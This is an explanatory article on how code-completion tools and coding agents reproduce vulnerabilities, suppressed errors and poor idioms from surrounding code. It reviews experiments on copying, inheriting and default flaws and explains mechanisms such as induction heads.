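# How code models copy flaws from the code around them

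## Background: what it means for a model to copy a flaw

Code models are large language models that write software. Some do code completion, filling in code at the cursor in an editor. Others are coding agents, which read a repository (the folder of files that makes up a project), edit it and run commands until they finish a task. Both use the surrounding code as a guide for the code they write. Programmers usually want this, because new code then matches the old in naming and structure, but the model can also copy mistakes.

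Take a small web service with one handler, a function that answers one kind of web request. It looks up a user's items by name:

```python
@app.get("/items")
def find_items():
    name = request.args["name"]
    query = ("SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = '" + current_user()
             + "' AND itemname = '" + name + "'")
    return jsonify(db.execute(query).fetchall())
```

The handler puts the visitor's input directly into a command in SQL, the language of database queries. This works for ordinary names. MITRE's *CWE-89*, the entry on SQL injection in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives an input that breaks code like this: `name' OR 'a'='a`. The quotation mark after `name` closes the quoted text early, so the rest becomes part of the command. Since 'a' always equals 'a', the database returns every user's items.

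Now a developer asks a model for another handler, one that finds orders by reference number. The model might join strings again:

```python
query = ("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE owner = '" + current_user()
         + "' AND reference = '" + ref + "'")
rows = db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

Or it might write a parameterized query, which sends the command and the values to the database separately, so that no value can turn into a command:

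```python
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE owner = ? AND reference = ?"
rows = db.execute(query, (current_user(), ref)).fetchall()
```

A test that looks up a real order passes either way. The joined string matches the rest of the file and is open to the same attack.

In *Copilot amplifies insecure codebases by replicating vulnerabilities in your projects*, Degges (2024) asked GitHub Copilot, a code completion tool, for a product-search query and got one with a named parameter. He then put a query built by joining strings into another open file, made exactly the same request, and got a query built by joining strings.

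### How existing code reaches a model

A model's context is all the text it receives as input: the prompt, open files, and any files an agent has read. Existing code can guide the model only if it is in the context. Language models can pick up patterns from this text without retraining, an ability called in-context learning, so it matters which code the context includes.

Early versions of Copilot put only the code before the cursor into the prompt. GitHub (2023) described two extensions. Fill-in-the-middle added the code after the cursor. Neighbouring tabs compared the code being written with the developer's other open files and added the best match. GitHub's engineers tested how good a match had to be and set a very low threshold, because even a poor match worked better than none. Neighbouring tabs raised users' acceptance of suggestions by 5% in relative terms, but acceptance measures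 whether programmers kept a suggestion, not whether the snippet behind it was sound. GitHub's current *Application card* for inline suggestions still lists surrounding code and snippets from open tabs among the inputs, along with the developer's edit history.

An agent finds its own context. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies its tools and standing instructions; Claude Code and Codex CLI are two examples. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the cycle. The harness sends the model a prompt. The model replies either with a final message or with a request to use a tool, such as a command that prints a file. In the latter case the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The old prompt stays in place as the beginning of the new one, so a file that the agent opened early on is normally still there when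 it starts writing. (When the conversation grows too long, the harness replaces it with a condensed version.)

In the web service, an agent given the orders task would probably search for existing handlers and open the one for items. Its context would then contain the full joined query, although the developer never mentioned that file. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the same pattern of searching and reading, and adds that each new session starts with a fresh context window, without the earlier conversation. Notes and instruction files can carry some information over, but otherwise only the repository carries over between sessions, so a flaw that an agent wrote in one session is part of the existing code in the next.

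### Vulnerabilities, suppressed errors, mocks and idioms

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit. Researchers sort vulnerabilities into the numbered classes of the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue that MITRE publishes. For example, CWE-89 is SQL injection, and CWE-22 is path traversal, in which an attacker uses a crafted file name to reach files outside the intended folder. These classes let researchers measure copying by checking whether the new code has the same kind of vulnerability as the old code, not just whether it has one.

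Error suppression is code that catches a failure and carries on without reporting it. In the orders handler it could look like this:

```python
try:
    rows = db.execute(query).fetchall()
except Exception:
    rows = []
```

If the database is down, the customer sees an empty list of orders and nobody learns of the fault. MITRE's catalogue has an entry for the general case, *CWE-390*, "Detection of Error Condition Without Action", and another for the empty exception block. MITRE illustrates the latter with a program that catches a division by zero and ignores it. The repaired version also keeps running, but it logs the error and deliberately sets a fallback value.

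*AIRA* (2026), a framework for auditing AI-written code, describes swallowed exceptions and broad catch-all blocks as a consistent tendency in such code. If that is right, models often suppress errors even without an example to copy, so a suppressed error in agent-written code is weak evidence that the agent copied it.

A mock is a stand-in for a real component in a test. A test of the orders handler might replace the database with an object that always returns one order, which makes the test fast and repeatable. Specialists distinguish five kinds of stand-in (dummy, stub, spy, mock and fake), but Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, follow common usage and call them all mocks. They warn that a mock and the real component can come to behave differently, and a passing test is then no longer evidence that the code works. A mocked database would accept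 the joined query, the parameterized query and a query with a misspelt table name.

An idiom is a customary way of writing something that the language allows in several ways. For example, code can return an identifier as a number or as text, and it can choose a label with a chain of conditions or with a lookup table. Often neither choice is wrong, which makes idioms useful to researchers because a test can accept both forms and leave the choice to the model. Some idioms are still poor because they make the code harder to change, even though they work today.

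Precedent is existing code in the repository that does a job similar to the one the agent has been given. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, divide it by location. They built a small service with handlers for tasks and handlers for projects, and asked agents to add another handler for tasks. The existing task handlers are local precedent because they belong to the part of the service being extended. The project handlers, in another part, are sibling precedent. In the web service above, the items handler is sibling precedent for orders. If the service already had a handler that listed orders, it would be local precedent.

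### Default, copying and inheriting

Suppose a reviewer opens the finished service and finds this:

```python
def lookup(table, column, value):
    return db.execute("SELECT * FROM " + table + " WHERE owner = '"
                      + current_user() + "' AND " + column + " = '"
                      + value + "'").fetchall()

@app.get("/orders")
def find_orders():
    return jsonify(lookup("orders", "reference", request.args["ref"]))
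```

The code is open to SQL injection, and at least three histories could have produced it.

If the repository had no database code when the model started, the model wrote both functions from what it had learned in training. The flaw is then its default, meaning what it writes when no relevant example is in its context. If the items handler was already there, and the model read it and built `lookup` on the same pattern, the model copied the flaw. Copying means writing a flaw in new code because similar existing code has it. If `lookup` was already there, and the model wrote only the short handler that calls it, the new lines don't repeat the flaw, but the orders page is still unsafe because it relies on `lookup`. In this case the model inherited the flaw. Inheriting means failing a new task because the new code depends on code that is already broken.

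The finished text is identical in all three cases. The commit history shows who added `lookup` and when, so it would reveal inheriting. It cannot distinguish a default from a copy, because the agent added the same lines in both cases.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Fixing `lookup` once fixes every handler that inherits the flaw from it. A copied flaw has to be fixed separately, and fixing it leaves the original in place, where the model can copy it again. If the model writes the flaw by default, cleaning up the repository helps only to the extent that good examples override the habit.

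A real case can involve both inheriting a flaw and copying it. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies inherited test failures, which are tests from earlier tasks that already fail in the code a later task starts from. In one example, from the open-source project python-unidiff, an agent's first change split the input into lines in a way that failed hidden tests. On the next task, the same agent succeeded when it started from the developers' version of the first change but failed when it started from its own, because it reused the defective logic from that change. The agent was both building on broken code and using it as a guide.

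### Fixing the task and varying the code around it

The finished code doesn't show where a flaw came from, so researchers change the surrounding code and compare the outputs. For the web service, the experiment needs three copies of the repository: one where the items handler builds its query by joining strings, one where it uses a parameterized query, and one with no database code. The model, harness, request for an orders handler, and tests are the same for all three. Because a model's output varies from run to run, each copy needs many runs.

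With invented figures, say the model writes a correct and secure handler in 90 of 100 runs with no database code around it, in 40 of 100 beside the joined string, and in 98 of 100 beside the parameterized query. The 10 failures in the bare repository measure the default. The further drop of 50 points is the harm done by the insecure precedent, and the rise of 8 points is the benefit of the secure one. The distance between the secure and insecure copies, here 58 points, is what Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, call the context-security gap:

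gap = (share correct and secure, with secure precedent) − (share correct and secure, with insecure precedent)

The gap combines the harm of bad precedent with the help of good precedent, so it is not a count of copied flaws. Only the bare repository can separate the two effects, and many real tasks have no bare version because the new code cannot work without the project around it. The comparison also can't show whether the flaw in any single run was copied. Of the 60 failures beside the joined string, about 10 would have happened anyway, and nothing in the output shows which ones.

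Researchers must also alter only the pattern they are testing. For one idiom, Zhu and colleagues replaced `task.id` with `str(task.id)` in existing handlers and changed nothing else in them. If they had rewritten the handlers more freely, a change in the agents' output could have had several causes. The new code must not call the altered code either. If the orders handler calls `lookup`, making `lookup` insecure makes the handler insecure even when the model writes the same lines as before, so the experiment measures inheriting instead of copying.

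The wording of the instructions also matters. In their trials with precedent, Zhu and colleagues told the agents to follow the conventions of the existing code, as many projects' contribution guidelines do, so those results reflect both the precedent and the instruction. To measure defaults, they used a bare repository, removing every existing handler but keeping the data model, in which task identifiers are integers. An agent that returns numeric identifiers there may be influenced by the data model.

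Measuring inheriting requires varying the starting code instead. Pan and colleagues ran each later task twice with the same agent and tests, once on top of the developers' earlier changes and once on top of the agent's own. The difference in results shows the total harm from the agent building on its own changes, whatever the cause. To find how much of that harm comes from starting with broken code, they then separated starting points that already failed earlier tests from those that passed them.

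### What each kind of evidence can establish

Completion experiments give researchers the most control, because researchers decide exactly what text the model sees. These experiments can show that a flawed example changes what a model writes next, but they provide little evidence about how often an agent searching a repository on its own would find such an example, or whether it would notice the flaw when running and checking its work.

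In agent experiments, the agent does its own searching and the researchers vary only what it can find, so a difference between conditions still has a known cause. These experiments are somewhat artificial, since somebody has to build or edit the repositories, and a single task shows only one step of copying. In a chain of tasks, the agent's own output becomes the starting point of its next task, which is the closest thing to a direct test of whether mistakes build up. But a chain can't separate the effects of copying flaws, inheriting them, and the difficulty of the later tasks unless the design includes a paired run like that of Pan and colleagues.

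Data from real repositories show how common a pattern is, but they are weaker evidence of its cause. Hora and Robbes found that coding agents added mocks in 36% of their commits that changed tests, compared with 26% for everyone else. Agents may use more mocks by default, copy them from projects that already have many, or be given more work that calls for mocks. Counting commits does not show which of these explains the difference. The split between agents and humans is also imperfect, because the study identifies agents by a commit's author and co-author lines. Code that a person accepted from a completion tool, or pasted in without credit, therefore counts as human.

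Reports from development teams and security firms are the weakest evidence of how often models copy flaws. Degges's Copilot demonstration, published by a company that sells security tools, is a single before-and-after pair, which can't rule out that the second answer would have differed anyway. Such reports do sometimes describe what controlled studies leave out, such as how a flaw got past review and what it took to remove it.

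## Why models continue the code they are shown

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a symbol. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the context and repeats. The probability of a whole piece of code is therefore a product:

P(code | context) = P(token 1 | context) × P(token 2 | context, token 1) × …

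In the first and largest stage of training, developers adjust the model to give high probability to the tokens that come next in a huge collection of text and code. This objective doesn't distinguish good code from bad. If files with one SQL query built by joining strings usually contain more, a model that predicts well must raise the probability of another after seeing the first.

### Prediction

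Suppose, with invented figures, that the training data come from two kinds of project. In 20% of projects the programmers habitually join strings, and 90% of their queries are built that way. In the other 80% they habitually use parameterized queries, and only 5% of their queries join strings. Before the model has seen any query, the chance that the next one joins strings is 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.22. One joined query in the context makes it much more likely that this is a project of the first kind:

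P(joining project | one joined query) = (0.20 × 0.90) / 0.22 ≈ 0.82

The chance that the next query also joins strings is then 0.82 × 0.90 + 0.18 × 0.05, or about 75%.

| Queries already in the context | Chance that this is a joining project | Chance that the next query joins strings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 22% |
| One parameterized | 3% | 7% |
| One joined | 82% | 75% |
| Two joined | 99% | 89% |

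The calculation describes a regularity in the training text, which the model can match without sorting projects into two kinds. The 75% figure is an accurate forecast of what the same programmers would write next, but a developer who asks for an orders handler wants a safe one, whatever those programmers would have written.

Chen and colleagues made this argument in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) about Codex, which was then a family of OpenAI code models and not yet an agent. They expected such a model to continue confused code with confused code and insecure code with insecure code, even if it could write better code. They also expected some flaws after fairly good code, like the 7% in the table.

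The test is old, but its design is still useful. The researchers took 158 short programming problems, each with a written description and tests, and wrote a subtly buggy solution for 30 of them. The bugs were small mistakes such as off-by-one errors and single-character slips, and the code usually ran but gave a wrong answer. Before each problem, the researchers placed three examples with correct solutions, three with buggy solutions, or none. The models wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after the correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. Some prompts included a comment telling the model to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs, which helped a little.

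The size effect is expected under the prediction argument, since a better predictor makes more use of its context, including the bad parts. Chen and colleagues considered another possible explanation, that buggy prompts may be so unlike the training data that the model performs worse on them. They thought this unlikely to matter much, because public code on GitHub contains plenty of similar bugs. Sun and colleagues found that agents from 2026 still write less secure code when the surrounding code is insecure, but these agents differ from the Codex models in too many ways for the result to extend the size trend.

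The argument leaves open what the model infers from a flawed example. The model could infer something broad, such as that the project is careless, or something narrow, such as that the project builds queries by joining strings. If the inference is broad, one kind of flaw should encourage others. The Codex experiment gives this some support, because its buggy examples solved unrelated problems and rarely contained a faulty line that the model could reuse. For current agents, however, the narrow inference fits the evidence better. In the agent experiments, Sun and colleagues surrounded the new application with insecure ones whose vulnerability classes could not occur in it, and its security changed little and in no consistent direction. When the surrounding applications were insecure in only one class, the extra vulnerabilities mostly belonged to that class.

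### Induction heads

Training a model to predict text rewards copying, and attention heads help explain how the network does it. Current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which compare the current position with earlier ones and bring information forward from those that match. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a pair of heads that together continue a pattern. If A came before B earlier in the text, and A has just appeared again, the heads make B more likely.

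In the web service, suppose the model has written `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE owner =` for the new handler. The next symbol largely settles the design. A quotation mark begins a joined string, and a question mark begins a parameterized query. Treating each word and symbol as one token, the mechanism works like this:

1. A head in an early layer adds to each position a record of the token before it. In the items handler, the quotation mark now carries the record "preceded by `=`".
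2. In a later layer, the induction head takes the current token, `=`, and searches for earlier positions with a matching record. It finds the quotation mark.
3. The induction head raises the probability of the token it found, so the model is more likely to write a quotation mark.

The match can cover several recent tokens, so `owner =` in the old query has more influence than an `=` elsewhere. If the items handler had used a placeholder, the same steps would have favoured the question mark. The rule works for any A and B, even in random sequences, and it doesn't check whether the earlier text was correct.

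Olsson and colleagues give an example of the mechanism going wrong in ordinary prose. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, "Mrs Dursley" appears twice before "Mrs Potter". Once the induction heads had formed during training, the model became worse at predicting "Potter" because it gave more probability to another "Dursley".

Researchers studied 34 transformers and found that induction heads appeared abruptly early in training, in the same period in which the models became much better at using earlier text. Removing the heads from small attention-only models removed almost all of that ability. The researchers proposed that similar heads, which match related text as well as exact repeats, also account for most in-context learning in large models. They ran no removal experiments on full-scale models, so their evidence there is only correlational.

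Later work gives that proposal mixed support. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Yin and Steinhardt tested 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, giving each one ten worked examples of a language task and then a new question. Accuracy fell most when they disabled function-vector heads, whose output represents the task that the examples have in common. Adding this output to a model can make it perform the task without any examples. In models above a billion parameters, disabling induction heads but leaving function-vector heads intact reduced accuracy about as much as disabling heads at random.

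Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Olsson's team measured how much easier later tokens are to predict than earlier ones, and on that measure Yin and Steinhardt also found a larger role for induction heads, except in the smallest models. The results also depend on the task. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested how well models continue artificial token sequences. Without induction heads, models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance, and a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse than it did with them.

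Copying a flaw in code probably draws on both mechanisms. Repeating `owner = '` symbol for symbol is what induction heads do. Writing a new helper that joins strings under different names requires the model to pick up the method without the exact text. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "symbolic induction heads", which take part in learning abstract relations from examples and whose output resembles function vectors. Applying these findings to flaws in code is still extrapolation, because none of the experiments used a repository, and their largest models are far smaller than those behind current agents. Formal theory covers even less. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) explains how training produces an induction head, but only for a minimal task and a modified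 two-layer transformer.

### When the examples are wrong

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) studied what happens inside a model when the examples in its prompt are wrong. They gave models text classification tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative, with up to 40 labelled examples in the prompt. The labels were either all correct or all wrong in a consistent way, with the classes swapped. For GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, accuracy was 28 percentage points lower with 40 wrong examples than with 40 correct ones. On tasks with more than two classes, the model chose the swapped label more often as the number of wrong examples grew, so its errors were not just random.

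The researchers then checked what the model would have predicted if it had stopped at each layer. The two prompts gave similar accuracy in the early layers. In GPT-J, accuracy diverged around layer 13, rising with correct examples and falling with wrong ones. Disabling everything after layer 16 raised its accuracy on the wrong prompts from 37% to 48% and lowered it on the correct prompts by about 1.5 points. Much of the drop in accuracy with wrong examples came from a few attention heads in late layers, which found similar earlier examples and made the model more likely to repeat their false labels. Disabling five of these heads narrowed the accuracy gap between correct and wrong prompts by 38.9% on average across 14 datasets, while disabling five random heads barely helped.

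So in GPT-J a better answer was available halfway through the layers, and later copying overrode it. It is uncertain how general this is. GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters, gained only about one point, within the margin of error, when the researchers disabled its late layers at a fixed depth. Halawi and colleagues connect this to code by analogy, suggesting that a novice who always uses the wrong method name gives a completion model much the same kind of prompt.

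The behavior of current agents shows a similar mismatch. After three agents had written vulnerable C or C++ code, Sun and colleagues asked them whether it contained any bugs. On average, the agents identified the specific vulnerability in 69.9% of cases. In a separate branch of the same conversation, the researchers asked why the agent had written the code that way. In 76.5% of their answers, the agents cited similar code elsewhere with a similar vulnerability.

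The first figure is good evidence that ignorance of the flaw is not the main problem, although asking about bugs prompts a search that the original task did not. The second figure is weaker evidence because an agent generates its explanation with the vulnerable example still in the context, and the explanation may not describe the computation that produced the code.

### Further training and standing instructions

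After a model learns to predict text, developers train it further on good responses to requests, or reward outputs that people prefer or that pass tests. Chen and colleagues proposed this further training in 2021 as a remedy for copied bugs. They also suggested removing buggy code from the training data, or labelling the data by quality so that users could ask for good code. But they noted that clean examples are difficult to collect because people find it hard to write code without bugs.

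Further training could also make copying worse. A model rewarded for passing a project's tests benefits from matching the project's names and structure. If a query built by joining strings and a parameterized query both pass, the reward doesn't favor the parameterized one, which is safe. This is a conjecture about how companies train their agents. The nearest evidence is that Halawi and colleagues found the same loss of accuracy in the late layers of three models that had been further trained to follow instructions, but those were older models doing text classification.

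Instructions from the harness, a project file or the developer's request influence a model in addition to its training. Sun and colleagues tested an instruction to "follow the same structure and code style" as the repository and found that it widened the context-security gap. A developer who writes this is probably thinking of file layout and naming, but the way a program builds its queries is arguably part of its code style too. The researchers advise harness developers to set defaults that encourage agents to assess existing code critically, and model providers to train on many tasks in which the existing code is vulnerable.

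Instructions can also counteract precedent. The comment about correct code barely helped the Codex models, but the agents that Zhu and colleagues tested usually followed a written rule that contradicted every existing handler. So a model that copies by default can do otherwise when its instructions clearly prioritize something else. Many requests contain no such instruction, and the agent has to decide how closely to follow the existing code.

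### When following the existing code is sensible

Models are often right to follow the existing code. The items query in the web service includes a condition that limits the results to the current user. The request for an orders handler doesn't mention this limit, so an agent that ignored the items handler might return every customer's orders. But the line containing the condition also builds the query by joining strings, so an agent that imitates the whole line reproduces both the access rule and the injection flaw.

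Zhu and colleagues point out that existing code shows what earlier programmers chose but rarely why. A programmer might have written a chain of conditions where a lookup table would do because of some old requirement, or just out of personal taste. Numeric identifiers might be an accident, or a mobile app might depend on them. An agent that cannot tell a constraint from a habit is better off conforming, because following a habit does little harm, while violating a real constraint can break the product.

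With vulnerabilities, copying the existing code does more harm than departing from it, but that code can still look like evidence that the pattern is safe. In C, a function that copies data without checking its length is safe if every caller has already checked it. An agent that sees several similar functions without a check could reasonably suspect that code elsewhere guarantees a safe length. This only partly excuses the failures in the C and C++ experiments, at best, because an agent could have checked whether the guarantee existed. When Sun and colleagues selected their tasks, they confirmed that each repository contained the information needed to identify and fix the vulnerability.

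The hidden-constraint explanation fits their web-service experiments less well. The neighbouring applications in those experiments were functionally independent of the new one, so their handling of visitor input placed no technical constraint on it. The agents still wrote less secure code when the neighbouring applications were insecure. The gap was much smaller than in the C and C++ projects, where the agents had to use the surrounding code to complete the task. Agents may give more weight to code that is relevant to the task, or they may read more of the surrounding code when they need it. The two kinds of task also differ in other ways that could explain the smaller gap.

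In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, moving an example to a different file could change what the agents wrote, even when the number of examples stayed the same. A count of precedents, as in the table of joined queries, would not predict this. The agents may have given more authority to closely related code, or they may have happened to open some files and not others.

Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, proposed that a model should treat flawed code as a hint and at worst discard it, so that it never does worse than with no code at all. The completion models they tested fell short of this standard. One solved 3.1% of problems after a flawed beginning and 9.3% without it. For the orders handler, meeting the standard means keeping the condition on the owner and dropping the joined string. General caution may not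 be enough. When Sun and colleagues warned agents against bringing in bugs from existing web services, the agents also gained less from secure examples than when told to follow the existing style, which suggests that the warning made them rely less on all existing code.

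## Experiments on code completion and editor suggestions

Early research on completion tools measured how often they wrote unsafe code without separating the causes. Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, gave GitHub Copilot 89 scenarios based on high-risk vulnerability classes, and about 40% of the 1,689 programs it produced were vulnerable. They varied the vulnerability class, the prompt and the domain, so the 40% figure reflects both Copilot's defaults and the influence of the prompts' contents. The figure is also out of date. A replication, *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot Generated Code* (2023), found that the share of vulnerable Python suggestions had fallen from 36.54% to 27.25%, according to Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) in *Comment Traps*.

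An overall rate like this can't show whether a tool copies flaws, because it involves no comparison of the same task with and without a flaw in the context. Some later experiments lack that comparison too.

### A flaw in the code being completed

Dinh and colleagues put the flaw in the function that the model had to complete. They started from HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, each with a description, a correct solution and tests. A script replaced one operator in the solution with its opposite, such as `+` with `-` or `>=` with `<`, and kept the change only if the solution then failed a test. The researchers cut off the altered solution at the changed line or a later one and asked a model to write the rest. Since one changed operator allows several cuts, 107 problems produced 1,896 items.

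One problem asks for a function that reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The flawed beginning looks like this:

```python
for idx, elem in enumerate(numbers):
    for idx2, elem2 in enumerate(numbers):
        if idx == idx2:        # the correct solution has !=
            distance = abs(elem - elem2)
```

The altered condition makes the function compare each number only with itself, which is the comparison the correct condition prevents. After the altered beginning, CodeGen-2B-mono, a model with 2 billion parameters, usually wrote the same continuation as after the correct one, returning true if the distance was below the threshold. The distance from a number to itself is always zero, so for the list 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and a threshold of 0.5, the finished function returns true when it should return false.

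The model could have completed the function correctly despite the wrong condition. When the partial code stopped one line earlier, right after the condition, the model sometimes wrote `continue`, which skips to the next pair. The condition then correctly kept the program from comparing an item with itself, and the model put the real comparison below it.

The models rarely produced working code from a flawed beginning. CodeGen-2B-mono passed the tests 54.9% of the time after correct beginnings and 3.1% after flawed ones. The other three models in the main comparison passed between 41.1% and 50.6% of the time after correct beginnings and 1% or less after flawed ones. A version of CodeGen with 16 billion parameters passed 68.9% of the time after correct beginnings but only 4.4% after flawed ones.

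These figures do not measure copying. In 90% of the items, CodeGen-2B-mono's most common completion was the same after the flawed beginning as after the correct one. When the researchers attached completions written after flawed beginnings to the correct beginnings, 40.8% passed, compared with 54.9% of the completions written after correct beginnings. In many cases, then, the new code was fine, and the program failed because it inherited the flaw in the line above. The dataset also includes only items whose original ending fails after the flawed beginning, so a model that writes the obvious ending is almost bound to fail.

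The result was different with mistakes that people had made. For a second dataset, Dinh and colleagues paired rejected programming contest entries with the same person's later accepted entry and had models complete the first half of each. After manual screening, 292 pairs remained. CodeGen-2B-mono passed 37.8% of the time after the accepted halves and 4.3% after the rejected ones. This time, attaching the completions written for the rejected halves to the accepted halves raised the pass rate only to 4.6%, so the flawed beginnings seem to have affected the new code as well. It is unclear from the pass rate whether the model repeated the mistake or wrote an ending that made sense only with the flawed half.

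### Old bugs in new completions

A model can also reproduce a bug that is nowhere in its context. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested this with Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from open-source Java projects that includes the code before and after each fix. They selected 546 bugs that programmers had fixed by changing existing lines. They gave seven models the code above each faulty line to continue, then compared the first line each model wrote with the buggy line and the fixed one.

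| Model | Identical to the old bug | Identical to the fix | Exact copies of the old bug, as a share of all buggy lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.84% | 27.66% | 82.61% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.67% | 22.89% | 51.12% |
| GPT-4 | 10.81% | 12.27% | 38.31% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 7.69% | 10.44% | 28.57% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.30% | 6.23% | 15.00% |

GPT-4o was as likely to write the historical bug, character for character, as the historical fix. In the last column, a line counts as buggy if it is identical to the historical bug or closer in wording to it than to the fix. The paper's abstract gives the average of this column as 44.44%, but the figures for the seven models average 36.7%.

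The classification relies on text similarity because a single new line can't be run as a program. A line that resembles the old bug might still work. Ten volunteers with programming backgrounds checked 300 cases and agreed with the automatic label in 83.7% of them. That agreement reasonably supports the overall pattern, but not small differences between models.

Guo and colleagues interpret exact matches as memorization, with the model recalling a buggy version that was probably in its training data. If they are right, the repeated bug is a default, since the context contained no example of it. But the code above the line could also lead the model to the same bug. In one of their examples, the correct code gets `iterator2` from an object called `p2`, but both the original programmer and GPT-3.5 wrote `p1`. The name `iterator2` implies a first iterator, presumably taken from `p1` just above.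 A model that had never seen the project could make this mistake by continuing the pattern, and the original programmer may have made it the same way.

The Defects4J experiment cannot separate these explanations because each bug comes with only one context. If the researchers had rewritten the code above the line without changing its meaning, a memorized bug should have become less common. They could also have tested bugs from code published after the models were trained, which the models could not have memorized. The near tie between bug and fix in GPT-4o's results fits both explanations, since it might occur if the model had memorized both versions or if it was choosing between two plausible variables.

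The researchers also chose ordinary lines of similar structure, mostly from the same files, and the models did better on those. GPT-4 reproduced the correct line exactly in 29.85% of the ordinary cases, compared with 12.27% of the bug-prone ones. Memorized bugs could explain part of the difference, but a line that an experienced programmer got wrong is probably also harder to complete than the lines around it.

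### Code that no longer runs

Programmers often disable code by turning it into a comment. The code no longer runs, but it remains in the file and therefore in a completion tool's context. Huang and colleagues found such code in 84.62% of 6,403 popular Python repositories. Their experiment isolates copying better than the previous two, because the flaw they added to the context didn't affect how the program runs.

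One experiment used 1,000 Python files in which CodeQL, GitHub's automated tool for finding defects, had detected a problem. The researchers cut out the defective lines, turned them into a comment, and inserted it at one of 11 positions, from eight lines above the gap to three lines below. Copilot and Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, then filled the gap, each using GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two models from 2024. CodeQL checked whether the original defect had come back.

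In one file, the missing lines set up an encrypted connection. When a comment above the gap contained the old code, Copilot used the same function call as the comment and specified no protocol version, which can allow the connection to use outdated encryption. Without the comment, Copilot specified a secure version.

The defect came back in all settings, with or without the comment, but the comment always made it more common. The largest rise was in Copilot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 416 defective completions per 1,000 to 658, which is the 58.17% relative increase that the paper highlights. Averaged over the 11 positions, the relative increase was between 21% and 25% for each combination of tool and model.

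Without any comment, 394 to 589 completions per 1,000 contained the original defect. The rest of the file may have prompted the defective code, the models may write it by default, or they may have seen these public files in training. Only the rise above this baseline is due to the comment. The researchers also inserted comments of the same length containing code without defects, and these led to fewer defects than the defective comments did. So the tools were responding to the content of the commented-out code, not just to the extra text.

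In Copilot, comments above the gap raised the number of defects by 5% to 13%, while those below it raised it by 44% to 58%. Huang and colleagues suspect that the cause is fill-in-the-middle, the technique that adds the code after the gap to the prompt. Cursor didn't show this difference with the same two models, so the cause is probably in the way Copilot builds its prompt, but the companies don't publish enough detail to confirm this.

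The study defines "defect" broadly. Only 207 of the 1,000 samples were security vulnerabilities, and 340 were maintainability problems, which make code harder to change. Models also reproduced vulnerabilities less often than other kinds of defect, so the headline figure does not give the rate for security flaws.

The researchers next deleted the second half of each commented-out passage. The remaining fragments still increased the number of defects in every setting, which suggests that the tools do more than copy verbatim. In Copilot, the average increase fell from 22.54% to 9.55% with GPT-4o and from 20.69% to 14.12% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In Cursor, it fell slightly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but grew from 25.07% to 31.99% with GPT-4o.

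Huang and colleagues show that a tool can finish a flawed pattern with only part of it to copy. They conclude that the tools reason from a partial defect to a complete one, but "reasoning" may be too strong a word. In cases like the encryption example, the fragment still contains the important part of the flaw. The first half of the comment includes the risky function call, and the defect lies in choosing that call and leaving out the protocol version, so a tool that picks up the call and completes it in the usual way will recreate the defect.

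### Recent edits and test code

Since 2025, editors have also offered next-edit suggestions. The tool predicts the developer's next change, which may be several lines away or in another file, and the developer accepts it by pressing Tab. Lyu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Tab, Tab, Bug*, examined the source code of Copilot and the Zed editor and found that the prompt contains recently viewed code and a record of recent edits, including text that the developer typed and then undid. A flaw can therefore remain in the prompt when it is no longer in any file.

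The researchers built ten Java scenarios for each source of context they tested. They ran each scenario ten times on Zeta, the openly available model behind Zed's suggestions, using prompts reconstructed outside the editor. They also ran each scenario once by hand in Cursor, Copilot, Zed and another editor, Trae.

| Where the unsafe material was | What counted as a failure | Zeta | Average of the four editors |
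|---|---|---|---|
| Recent edits | Building an SQL query by joining strings in a file that used parameterized queries | 33% | 55% |
| Undone edits | Bringing back a password or key that the developer had typed and removed | 100% | 90% |
| A recently viewed settings file | Writing a secret from that file into the code | 70% | 77.5% |
| Test code | Using the tests' unsafe handling of file paths in production code | 100% | 100% |

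Lyu and colleagues don't report the same scenarios with the unsafe material removed, so the rates are not increases over a baseline. Some rows are stronger evidence of copying than others. A model is unlikely to come up with a particular deleted password by itself, so a completion that contains it is strong evidence that the model took it from the context. The SQL result is also fairly strong evidence, because the model had to go against the safe queries in the current file. The 100% rate for test code is weaker evidence. Test code can often be careless because nobody outside the team runs it, but a model that omits file path checks by default would fail these scenarios even if it had never seen the tests.

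In another set of scenarios, the context contained no unsafe example and only indicated that the code should encrypt or hash something. Zeta defaulted to a weak method in 90% of runs, and the four editors did so in 57.5% of theirs.

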